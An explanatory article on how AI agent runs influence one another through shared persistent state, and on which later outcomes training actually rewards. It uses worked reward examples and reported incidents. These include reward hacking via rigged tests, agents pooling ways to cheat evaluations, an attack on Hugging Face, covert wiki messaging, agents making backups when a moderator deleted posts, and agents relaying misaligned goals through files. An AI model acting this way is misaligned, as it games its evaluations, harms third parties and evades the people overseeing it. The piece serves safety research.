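# Defining an AI agent's episode by its effects on shared persistent state

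## What an episode is and what outlives it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical score. An episode is the stretch of activity over which the training process adds up the scores. A game of chess is a typical episode. It starts from the same position every time and ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and nothing on the board carries over to the next game. Episodes are harder to mark off for AI agents that work on real files and databases. An agent may finish a task on Monday, leaving an edited document that another agent reads on Tuesday. Whether Tuesday's result belongs to Monday's episode determines which consequences the training encourages an agent to bring about.

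### Agents, runs and rewards

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, query databases or operate a web browser. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, divide any such system into four parts: the model, a "harness" that builds its prompts, stores its memory and carries out its tool calls, the environment in which those calls take effect, and the user or institution that delegates the task. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from its first input to its last action.

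*Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works during a run. The model generates text until it emits a tool call. The harness intercepts the call, executes it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This text sits in the context window, the finite sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can attend to. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the window "the only information available at generation time". A new run therefore has no information about earlier runs except what the harness loads into the window and what the agent reads for itself.

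Reinforcement learning describes the same loop more abstractly. The environment has a state. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action, for which it may receive a reward, a single number. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define a policy as a function from the history of observations, actions and rewards to a probability for each possible next action. In a language-model agent the model's internal parameters fix this function, and training adjusts them to raise the expected sum of rewards. If an episode has T steps, and step t brings reward r(t), the sum is

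G = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T).

Researchers who train language-model agents often treat each run as one episode. In *EnvRL* (2026), an episode is one multi-turn exchange between agent and environment, which ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of steps. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives its only reward when the interaction ends. Such definitions set when an episode ends but don't limit what the agent's actions may leave behind in the environment.

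### The reset between episodes

In a simulator or a board game the omission does no harm, because the environment returns to a standard starting state before each episode, so the way one episode ends doesn't affect the next. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, showed how heavily training depends on this assumption. Training algorithms run thousands or millions of trials, each from a fresh starting state, and typical set-ups reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. When a robot is learning to close a door, somebody has to open it again after every success. A robot that keeps a house clean gets no resets and has to carry on from whatever mess it left. Standard methods performed worse as Sharma and colleagues made resets rarer.

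Resetting an environment is easier in software than in a house, but someone still has to do it completely. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, recommends starting every trial of an agent from a clean environment, and mentions leftover files and cached data as things that can remain from earlier trials. In some of the company's internal tests, its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past code changes) from previous trials.

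Some experiments deliberately keep state between episodes. To test whether agents act on facts from earlier sessions, Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, had groups of four to six episodes share the same customers and records. In one episode, a customer might agree on a partial refund and tell the agent not to pay it yet. In a later episode, the agent had to remember the amount and pay it. Some agents paid immediately, so the later episode passed its check because the refund had already been made. Mishra and Mishra changed the scoring so that an episode succeeds only if the check turns from false to true during that episode. Across 9,940 episodes, 22 later episodes began with the check already satisfied, and the new rule counts all 22 as failures. The rule prevents a later episode from getting credit for an earlier payment, but it also fails a run that finds the refund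 paid and correctly does nothing. It does not by itself penalize the run that paid too early.

### State that survives a run

The refund is an example of shared persistent state, which is anything that outlasts a run and that other runs can read. Project files are the most familiar kind. Zhang and colleagues note that software projects now commonly contain rule files, which tell an agent what conventions to follow, and that the harness often loads these files before the run starts. Agents also leave patches, intermediate results and tool outputs in the project directory, and later sessions often re-read them.

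Designers often want an agent's effects to outlast its episode. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory where Claude can create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* reports that, for projects too large for one context window, Anthropic's engineers have one agent set up the environment and another make progress session by session. Each session leaves artifacts that the next one needs to continue the work.

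Other kinds of state carry influence less visibly. A database row, such as a booking or a changed configuration value, alters the answer to a later query even though nobody wrote it as a message. A shared document mixes the edits of several agents with those of people. A cache, which stores copies of earlier results to save time, fills up during ordinary work. Searches can also leave traces, because some commercial websites turn each query into a lasting public page. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out that agents that take the same web-research test many times leave fragments of their searches in public web addresses this way.

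The model's parameters also outlast a run, but only training changes them. If no training update happens between two runs, the second starts with the same policy as the first and an empty context window, so the first can influence it only through the environment.

### Why designers want a boundary

An episode's boundary limits what an agent has reason to do. Myopic training is meant to give an agent no reason to pursue outcomes beyond its current episode or, in the strictest versions, its current step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contains an early statement of the idea that an agent maximizing only its present reward has no incentive to carry out long-term plans or to accept a bad result now for a benefit later.

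The worry behind it is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small two-step example, in which an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that the training process graded with those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code would pass. The paper's method gives the test-writing step no credit for later rewards, and under it the agent did not learn the trick.

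This appeals to designers because nobody has to recognize a bad plan in order to discourage it. Training gives no reward for a plan whose benefits come only after the boundary, however clever or obscure the plan is. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their method removes only the incentive that training would otherwise supply, so a model may still pursue such a plan for reasons it acquired elsewhere. An agent trained this way will also miss good long-range strategies that no human foresaw.

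An agent's incentives depend on where its episode actually ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents the cleanest theoretical design. Its hypothetical agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and the episode ends when the operator opens the door. The agent chooses actions only to maximize its reward for the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has already received all of that reward, so it has no use for power over the outside world.

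The argument for myopic training assumes that an agent cannot affect the outside world until its episode ends, and that nothing after the episode can affect the reward it is trained on. Both assumptions may be false for an agent with access to a shared folder. It changes the folder during its run, so another run can react in time to alter its reward. And if the training process pools the rewards of several runs, an edit can raise the pooled reward long after the run that made it has finished. In either case, myopic training does not work as promised, even though the designer's definition of the episode has not changed.

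### Causal graphs

A causal graph can represent such influences. Each node is a quantity of interest, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. For example, air pressure has an arrow to the reading on a barometer and another to tomorrow's weather. A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and a change in the quantity at its start can change the quantity at its end.

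An intervention sets one variable by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it, and leaves every other mechanism in the causal graph unchanged. For example, pushing a barometer's needle to "storm" intervenes on the reading but doesn't change the weather, because no causal path leads from the needle to the weather, even though the two are normally correlated. Similarly, if an agent's later runs do better on days when a note exists, the note may have helped, or an easy week may have both left time for writing notes and produced easy tasks. Adding the note by hand and then removing it distinguishes between these explanations. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks which nodes are decisions and which are rewards.

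### Two runs and a note

In a small example of the difficulty, run 1's task is to fix a fault in a computer system. After fixing it, the agent may also write a note about the cause in a shared document. Run 2, the next day, is a separate task on the same system and goes much better if the note is there. Let F = 1 if the document contains the note and F = 0 if it does not. Writing the note takes time, which lowers run 1's score by one point.

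| | Run 1's reward (R1) | Run 2's reward (R2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note (F = 0) | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Note (F = 1) | 9 | 10 | 19 |

Let A be run 1's decision whether to write the note. The graph has three arrows: A → R1, because writing takes time; A → F, because writing puts the note in the document; and F → R2, because run 2 reads it. Intervening on F shows that writing the note lowers R1 directly but raises R2 only through the document. If run 1 does not write the note and a human colleague pastes the same note into the document overnight, run 1 keeps its 10 and run 2 also earns 10, for a total of 20. If run 1 writes the note and somebody deletes it before run 2 starts, the rewards are 9 and 4, for a total of 13.

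If the episode ends with run 1, not writing the note earns more reward (10 versus 9). If the episode includes both runs, writing it earns more (19 versus 14). If training counts run 2's reward at a fraction w of its value, writing the note earns 9 + 10w and not writing it earns 10 + 4w, so writing is better when w is greater than 1/6.

The figures are the same whatever the note contains, so the longer episode is not necessarily the right one, even though leaving a note about a fault is good practice. Run 2 might earn its 10 because the note explains the fault, or because it explains how to satisfy the automatic check without doing the work. Training that rewards run 1 for the first kind of note rewards it equally for the second, unless the reward can distinguish between them. Training that stops at run 1 encourages neither kind and penalizes useful documentation by one point.

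The question of whether F or run 2's reward (R2) is part of run 1's episode has two readings. On the first, the episode includes everything run 1 affects. Both F and R2 are then part of it, since each lies on a causal path from A, regardless of how the agent is trained. An episode defined this way has no obvious end, because if a third and a fourth run consult the document, their results depend on A too.

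On the other reading, the episode covers what run 1 is rewarded for affecting, which depends on the training process. If only R1 enters the update that follows run 1, the note brings run 1 no credit, although it changes run 2's reward by six points. If R1 and R2 both enter, run 1 can also earn reward through the path from A through F to R2. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), separates the "intuitive episode", the unit that designers find natural, from the "incentivized episode", the span of consequences that training directly pressures a model to optimize.

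*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a related distinction using the example of a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The system could raise its score by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. In the paper's terms, the incentive is present because this behaviour would improve the score, and it is hidden if the learning algorithm does not account for how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. When the incentive is hidden, the system may still drive some users away, but nothing in its training pushes it to do so.

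The two readings also require different evidence. To find out whether run 1 affects R2, an engineer can delete the note, repeat run 2 under the same conditions and compare the rewards. The engineer has to examine which rewards enter the policy update, and which actions they reinforce, to find out whether training credits run 1 with the difference.

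## How one run reaches another through shared state

Ending a run at a time limit does not undo its changes to files, database rows or web pages. Starting the next run with a fresh context window doesn't undo them either, since it only excludes the earlier run's text. The changes affect a later run only if a short series of events follows, and any of those events may not occur.

### The four steps of a crossing

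Influence crosses from one run to another in four steps:

1. Run 1 writes something to shared persistent state.
2. What it wrote survives until another run can reach it, usually after run 1 has ended.
3. Run 2 reads it, either because the harness loads it into the context window or because the agent opens it.
4. Run 2 acts differently from how it would have acted otherwise.

In the note example, run 1 records the cause of the fault, the document stays in place overnight, and run 2 opens it and goes straight to the cause. If somebody deletes the note, or if run 2 never opens the document or reads the note but ignores it, run 2's reward stays at 4.

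Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, describe the process with three functions. W writes to the shared state, R retrieves part of it, and f is the agent. A user u makes a request x, and the agent responds with an output y and actions a. For a later user u′ with a request x′:

new state = W(old state, u, x, y, a)

retrieved view = R(current state, u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, retrieved view)

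Survival, which has no separate function here, depends on how much of the new state in the first line remains in the current state in the second line when the later request arrives.

Suppose the note survives until run 2 with probability s, run 2 reads a surviving note with probability r, and run 2 acts on a note it has read with probability c. Writing the note then raises run 2's expected reward by 6 × s × r × c points. With s = 0.9, r = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the gain is about 2.2 points instead of 6. Writing the note still lowers run 1's reward by one point, so it raises the combined expected reward only if s × r × c is greater than 1/6.

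These probabilities vary widely between systems. For example, r is close to 1 for anything in a rule file that the harness loads before every run, but may be close to 0 for a stray file in a large project directory. Two runs may also overlap in time. The written state then needs to last only until the other run reads it, and each run can influence the other before either ends.

Agents leave traces, notes and messages in shared state. A trace is an accidental by-product of ordinary work, such as a cache entry left by a download. A note is for the writer's own later use, such as a list of failed attempts, and helps when a task is too long for the agent's context window. A message is for other agents to read. A later run can act on any of these, whatever the writer intended. An instruction not to contact other agents covers only messages, so an agent that follows it will still leave traces and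 notes.

### Search traces on the open web

In March 2026 Anthropic described traces that agents had accidentally left on the web, which it found while testing its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Some shopping sites turn search queries into lasting pages, even when they sell nothing that matches, so the agents' searches left pages behind. Agents working on the same question tend to break it down in similar ways and type similar queries, and later agents came across these pages while searching.

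One agent realized that "multiple AI agents have previously searched for this same puzzle" and that the pages did not contain real matches. None of the agents needed to intend to communicate, and each new round of testing can add more pages.

A query is seldom an answer, but it may contain an earlier agent's guess or a useful way to split the question into parts. A later agent that reads it could save time or follow a wrong guess. Anthropic's account is good evidence that agents wrote queries to shared state, that the queries persisted, and that later agents read them. It is weaker evidence that the later agents acted differently as a result, because an agent can recognize a trace without changing its answer.

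Anthropic did measure the effect of another kind of contamination on the same benchmark. A correction to the model's published results reported that an improved detector had flagged 11 solutions that a multi-agent version of the system had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic removed the leaked material and reran those 11 problems, and the system answered eight correctly. The multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

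Repeating a run with the suspect state removed is the same test as deleting the note and repeating run 2. The three lost answers are consistent with help from the leak, but an agent can also fail a hard question on a second attempt by chance. The corrections count unintended solutions, not search traces, so we can't tell from the scores how often a trace changed an answer.

### One user's convention in another user's answer

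Yang and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the changed action directly. They studied agents that serve several users from one shared store, and asked how often something sensible one user had said would spoil the answer given to another user.

In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients, and the agent correctly answers 0. A second user asks the same thing but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, which makes the correct answer 2. The agent stores this exchange. When a third user asks the original question with no explanation, the agent applies the second user's definition and wrongly answers 2 instead of 0.

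The experiment used two systems, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to query hospital databases, and stores past questions with the code that answered them so it can reuse the code as an example. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the agent sees the full history of every user's conversations. Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions, such as rounding costs to the nearest whole number or reserving one channel for announcements. They paired each convention with up to three related tasks from later users and ran every pair three times. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the convention.

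The contamination rate is the share of later runs whose output changed because the earlier exchange was in the shared state. Yang and colleagues measured it again after adding a filter that used a language model to rewrite each exchange before storage, removing personal preferences and local definitions.

| Data | Conventions | Contamination rate | Rate with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III (hospital records) | 11 | 60% | 41% |
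| eICU (hospital records) | 14 | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 9 | 57% | 6% |

Most of these failures would have been hard for a user to notice. On eICU, the agent gave a confident wrong answer in 98% of them and returned nothing in the other 2%. On MIMIC-III, which has a more complicated database, the agent returned nothing in 41% of failures because the borrowed code broke more often.

The filter worked well on Slack because the stored state there was conversation. In the hospital systems, it removed the sentence explaining a convention but not the stored code, which still contained the rounding step or the altered date range. The agent copied the code and so applied the convention. The convention therefore had two causal paths to the later answer, one through text and one through code. Anyone who looks only for messages when listing influences between runs will miss the path through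 code.

These rates are high partly because Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would cause errors if the agent reused them, and later tasks to which those conventions were relevant. In terms of the note, they made sure it was written and survived, then measured how often it was both read and changed what the agent did. They counted only harmful changes, so the rates exclude a stored exchange that helps a later user, although that is also a crossing.

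GPT-4o is an old model, but newer work has found the same failure in others. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) examined four models with a shared memory that labelled each preference with the user it came from and instructed the agent to treat the current user's preferences as authoritative. Agents still adopted another user's naming rules in code. In the paper's examples from service tasks, they misused other users' preferences, such as those for a hot drink and business-class flights. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* covers 20 models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters and reports contamination in every one, at rates from 20% to 100%. The rate fell to zero when the stored content had no name attached. The injected facts that corrected themselves were those that conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

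### Paths between separate containers

The users in these experiments shared a memory on purpose. Evaluators of agents usually want to keep runs separate, so they run each task in its own container, a lightweight environment with its own files and programs. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) checked how well such set-ups separate runs in 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories. The cases covered agents that write code, operate browsers and phones, or call business software. The researchers read the default settings and published launch instructions, and ran five local tests of particular channels and barriers.

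The clearest result comes from mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent. Its default settings put two containers it started on the same network. Wu and colleagues ran a small file service in one container and tried to read from it in the other. A first attempt, before they sent anything, failed. They then sent three newly generated markers, and all three arrived unchanged. The receiving container had no copy of the file, and the two containers shared no folder. When they switched off the receiver's network, it could still run commands but could no longer read the markers.

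That last step is an intervention, and it confirms that the network was the path. But the test involved no language model, and the researchers supplied the sender's address. An agent would have to find or guess the address and have a reason to use it. The path also lasts only while the sending container is running, so it can connect overlapping runs but cannot by itself carry anything to a run that starts after the container stops.

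One run can affect another through shared storage. In WebArena, a benchmark in which agents operate realistic websites, each agent can have its own browser while the sites use the same accounts and databases. An order or post that one agent creates may then be visible to another, including one that starts later. Wu and colleagues identified this possible channel from the source code but did not demonstrate a transfer. They also note that the software limits which tasks run at the same time, which reduces interference.

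In SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, one run can affect another after the agents have finished. The scoring program gave two attempts at the same task differently named result files but a shared workspace, and a test confirmed that one attempt could overwrite the other's material there. Run 1 can therefore change run 2's reward without run 2 reading anything or acting differently, because the scoring program reads the overwritten material. A search for effects between runs that examines only what agents read would miss this one.

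Other set-ups blocked the channels that Wu and colleagues tested. Harbor, another evaluation framework, creates a separate network for each project, and a direct read between two projects timed out. The retail section of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, loads fresh data for each trial. Separate task numbers or containers are therefore weak evidence that two runs are independent. Independence depends on the underlying network settings, accounts and storage, which can differ between installations of the same benchmark.

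### Message boards among OpenAI's agents

In 2026, agents at OpenAI found channels of this kind and used them on a large scale. The company ran agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and usually intended them to work alone. Many could install software through Artifactory, a package store that other agents also used.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, though it reasoned that a reply was unlikely. By July 4 heavy use by agents had brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. Agents could still read from and write to Artifactory, and on July 8 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation started a new board there.

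METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count for this second board. It was written by three researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them used the board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

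On the first evening, most messages on the board were questions and requests for help. Later, most shared information and ideas, especially about ways to cheat on the evaluation. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the agent that had founded the board. The founder gave the newcomer a file of its research so far, so the newcomer could build on hours of another run's work even though it had started with a fresh context.

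OpenAI's account gives direct evidence that messages changed what agents did. One agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, and other agents discussed the request in their reasoning and decided to wait. An attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of projects on the board, and around 700 agents eventually joined it.

The board grew out of traces that agents left unintentionally. According to METR, before any agents began to communicate deliberately, they could see records of packages that other agents had installed. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication often began when an agent left a note or file as an external memory for itself. Other agents noticed it and realized that they could use the same place to work together. Accidental traces and private notes can thus lead to deliberate messages, because agents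 learn from them that other agents exist and where to reach them.

A separate group of OpenAI agents used public wikis. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, traced their activity through the edit histories of DSEWiki, a nearly dormant German site about programming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the collective's count of 18,000 posts, in which agents on a web-research task asked one another for answers. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 different self-given names over six weeks. The number of runs may be higher or lower than the number of names, since one agent can use several names and several agents can use the same one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, puts the activity at more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months and reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident.

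Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, sets out the dates:

| Date (2026) | Activity |
|---|---|
| May 11 | Agents post test edits on another wiki |
| May 24 | Agents begin posting lists of links on DSEWiki |
| June 2 | A human moderator notices the posts and cleans them up |
| June 16 | A week of about 13,000 edits begins |
| June 19 | Agents notice that a moderator is deleting pages and start making backup copies |
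| June 22 | Activity falls to zero |
| July 1–2 | A last burst of edits on a different topic |

The backup copies matter for the second step of a crossing, which is survival. Survival usually depends on the environment, such as how long a cache keeps its entries or whether somebody tidies a folder, but here the agents themselves acted to make their posts last.

Willison infers from the messages that the agents' tasks had a time limit and the agents left answers for one another to finish in time. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) also describes a timed test. If so, the time limit meant to bound each run also made other runs' work more useful to that run.

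It remains unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that reinforcement learning may have built knowledge of the site into the model, which would have led new agents to it. Wu and colleagues list other possibilities, including an undiscovered channel, common material in the task instructions, and independent discovery. If Willison's suggestion is right, the wiki's content passed between runs through shared state, while its location passed through the model's parameters. Deleting the pages would then have interrupted only the transfer of content.

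### How common crossings are

In ordinary deployments, state routinely passes from one run to another, because a shared memory or common rule file is designed to keep what one run writes so that later runs can read it. Nobody has measured how often this state changes a later run's result, or how often it does so in a way the designers did not intend.

The figures from OpenAI's evaluation are a poor guide to how often runs reach each other through shared state. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% posted on the board. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set, and they ran under weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so an ordinary office agent may have much less reason to look for help. On the other hand, the figure leaves out agents that only read the board, and some communication that the investigators' data did not capture. OpenAI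 says it found only "rare cases" of agents without communication tools collaborating through side channels during training.

The number of affected websites doesn't give a rate either. The count rises as volunteers search more widely, and there is no matching total of runs that could have written to a public page and didn't. Within days of the first reports, Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 more sites, with activity both before and after the dates in the original findings. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents "wrote to several internet sites".

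To estimate how often one run affects another in a particular deployment, an engineer could log every time a run reads state that another run wrote, then repeat a sample of the reading runs with that state removed. The log would have to cover more than the dedicated memory tool. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals in their instructions. The agents saved these goals for later agents to pursue, and when the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

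## Which later outcomes training rewards

Run 1 can change run 2's reward through a shared document, but training reinforces this only if run 2's reward makes the model more likely to repeat run 1's choice. Whether it does depends on the rule that turns rewards into changes in the model's parameters.

### Intuitive and incentivized episodes

Carlsmith's intuitive episode is the unit that designers find natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a chatbot. The incentivized episode is harder to identify because it depends on which consequences training pressures the model to optimize.

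Training adjusts a model's parameters in a direction called the gradient. Under Carlsmith's causal test, a consequence belongs to the incentivized episode if the gradients applied after it depend on it. Training that runs from January 1 to July 1 cannot respond to anything that happens after July 1, so its incentivized episode lasts at most six months and may be much shorter.

The two kinds of episode often coincide because designers tend to give the reward at the end of the intuitive episode, reset the environment before the next one, and choose units that have no obvious way to affect each other. Shared persistent state undermines the reset and the separation between units, but not the timing of the reward. The two kinds can also differ without any shared state. A language model learns by predicting the next token, but training also rewards it for computation that helps with later tokens,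 so a designer who called each token an episode would misjudge what training encourages.

Gradients can also depend on a forecast of later outcomes. Suppose a grader reads the shared document at the end of run 1 and adds two points for any note that looks useful. Writing the note then raises run 1's reward from 10 to 11, so training reinforces it. If somebody deleted the note overnight, run 2's reward would fall from 10 to 4, but run 1's update would stay the same because it does not depend on what happens in run 2. Carlsmith excludes such forecasts from the definition but notes that they could produce a model that plans far ahead even though its incentivized episodes are short.

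### An objection to the definition

Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode as the unit beyond which training does not directly pressure the model to care about consequences. One objection is that no unit shorter than the whole of training has this property by definition, because we know in advance only that events after training cannot influence it. Any shorter boundary has to be established by studying a particular training process, and the finding could be wrong.

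The second, more serious part of the objection is that we can know which events supply the rewards without knowing what those rewards favour. If designers could read a model's goals from its internal activity, they could reward it within each ten-minute episode for caring about the next ten years. Training would then favour a goal that extends beyond the episode, even though every reward arrived during it.

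In less contrived cases, a correlation is enough for training to favor a model that cares about later outcomes. A model that aims to make later runs go well will tend to write notes that look useful, so a grader who rewards such notes may produce a model with that aim. The same update changes the model's behavior outside the episode as directly as its behavior inside it.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, and might do just as well in training. A company might reward a model now for actions that seem likely to raise profits years later. If the company judges those actions well enough, the policy that earns the most reward may be one that pursues long-term profit. Carlsmith still calls such goals "beyond-episode", because the later profits themselves never affect the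 gradients.

The episode's boundary determines which outcomes training can use to correct the model, although the objection shows that we can't infer the model's goals from the boundary alone. If run 2's reward has no effect on how often the model writes notes, the model may still write them for other reasons, but training won't favor notes that help run 2 over notes that only look helpful. An engineer can investigate this by reading the training code and running experiments. Carlsmith recommends both, and warns that people will easily mistake the intuitive episode for the incentivized one.

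### The note under a plain policy gradient

Carlsmith's test, applied literally, gives an awkward answer for the two runs and the note. If both runs train the same model, the update after run 2 uses run 2's reward. The note changed that reward, so the gradient depends on the note's effect, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to write notes.

The simplest training rule for this purpose is REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method. After each run it raises the probability of the actions taken, in proportion to the reward that followed. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability p of writing the note, through the standard S-shaped curve p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). After a run, the rule changes θ by

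α × (reward) × (slope of the log-probability of the chosen action),

where α is a small step size. On this curve the slope is 1 − p for writing and −p for not writing. If only run 1's reward counts, writing brings 9 and not writing brings 10, so the average change is

α × [p × (1 − p) × 9 − (1 − p) × p × 10] = −α × p(1 − p).

The result is negative, so training makes the note less likely. Run 2's gain of 6 appears nowhere in the calculation.

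The gain does appear in run 2's own update. Suppose run 2 also decides whether to write a note, this time for a third run. The six points it inherited from run 1 multiply the slope for whichever choice it makes, and on average they contribute

α × [p × (1 − p) × 6 − (1 − p) × p × 6] = 0.

When a run inherits a useful note and then writes one, training pushes the model strongly towards writing. When a run inherits a useful note and writes nothing, training pushes the model the other way, and the two effects cancel on average. They cancel even if run 2's choice depends on what it read in the first note, because they cancel separately for each thing it might have read. The inherited points therefore add noise to the updates but don't, on average, push the model towards or away from writing.

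Carlsmith was unsure whether starting an episode in a better position than the agent expected might reinforce the policy that led to that position. Under a plain policy gradient it does not, and subtracting an expected reward from the actual reward does not change this, provided the expected reward does not depend on the action the agent is about to take.

If run 2 can choose whether to open the document, training does teach it to read, because opening the document when the note is there raises run 2's own reward from 4 to 10. Separate rewards therefore encourage runs to use what others have left in shared state, but discourage them from leaving anything there that lowers their own reward. Under this pressure alone, notes that lower the writer's reward would gradually disappear, leaving little to read. Other runs could still find traces, which don't lower the writer's reward, and agents'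 notes to themselves, which raise the writer's reward within the same run.

### Replies, pooled rewards and group scores

When runs overlap, a note can increase the reward of the run that wrote it. Suppose posting a request for help lowers run 1's reward by one point, and a reply that arrives before run 1 ends raises it by four. Posting the request then increases run 1's expected reward if such a reply comes more than a quarter of the time. The request affects run 1 through another agent before run 1's reward is final, even though run 1's time limit hasn't changed.

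This reinforces asking for help more readily than giving it. The agent that replies spends time on another agent's task, so a plain policy gradient discourages replying unless the agent gets something in return. Exchange solves this problem when offering an answer makes an agent more likely to get its own question answered, because both agents can then gain within their own runs.

Designers can also reward the help itself by pooling rewards. When OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2, a setting called "team spirit" determined how far each agent's reward depended on the team's average instead of its own score. With two runs and a team spirit of τ, run 1 would receive

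(1 − τ) × R1 + τ × (R1 + R2)/2.

Writing the note changes this by −1 + 3.5τ, so training favours the note once τ is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

Pooling makes helping worthwhile, but agents may still fail to learn to help. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a small grid world where two agents each have a locked door and share a single key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. The first agent loses nothing by dropping it, but neither agent can see when the other has dropped the key.

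Agents trained with any of nine learning algorithms, several designed for teams, opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Malenfant and Richards then told each agent what its own last action had been. With this information, simple policy-gradient agents did much better than chance, but agents trained with the team algorithms still failed. The agents apparently needed a record of having dropped the key before they could connect that action with the later reward. A language-model agent usually has such a record in its context window, so this obstacle may be smaller for it, but it still faces a long delay between an action and a reward that depends on somebody else.

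Some ways of combining rewards punish help. Group-relative methods, which are common in training language models, make several attempts at a task and score each by how far its reward exceeds the group's mean. This score is the attempt's advantage. Suppose run 1 and run 2 form a group of two:

| | R1 | R2 | Mean | Run 1's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 10 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Note | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |

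Writing the note lowers run 1's advantage by 3.5 points. Run 2's gain of 6 raises the mean by 3, which accounts for 3 of those points, and the time spent writing accounts for the other half-point. Some versions also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. With only two runs, the better run then gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however large the gap.

The penalty depends on who reads the note. In a group of eight, a note that helps one other member lowers its writer's advantage by about 1.6 points, and a note that helps all seven lowers it by about 6.1. If the readers belong to other groups, their gains don't affect the writer's advantage. An engineer who knows only that a lab "trains on groups of runs" therefore can't tell whether training encourages help, discourages it or does neither.

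### Selection and averaging in simple learners

Krueger and colleagues studied the same problem under the name auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. One example is a note that changes what the next run reads, and another is their news recommender that drives away users. They designed very small "unit tests" to find out which algorithms learn to cause such shifts to get later reward.

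One test is a prisoner's dilemma between successive time steps, in which an agent plays against its own previous choice:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the previous step | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected at the previous step | −0.5 | −1 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the algorithms to ignore all future reward, so an algorithm passed if it mostly defected. REINFORCE, with a single parameter for the probability of defecting, almost always passed, which matches the calculation for the note.

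Adding an outer loop that selects whole models changed the results. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained with REINFORCE, which had led to defection without the outer loop. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

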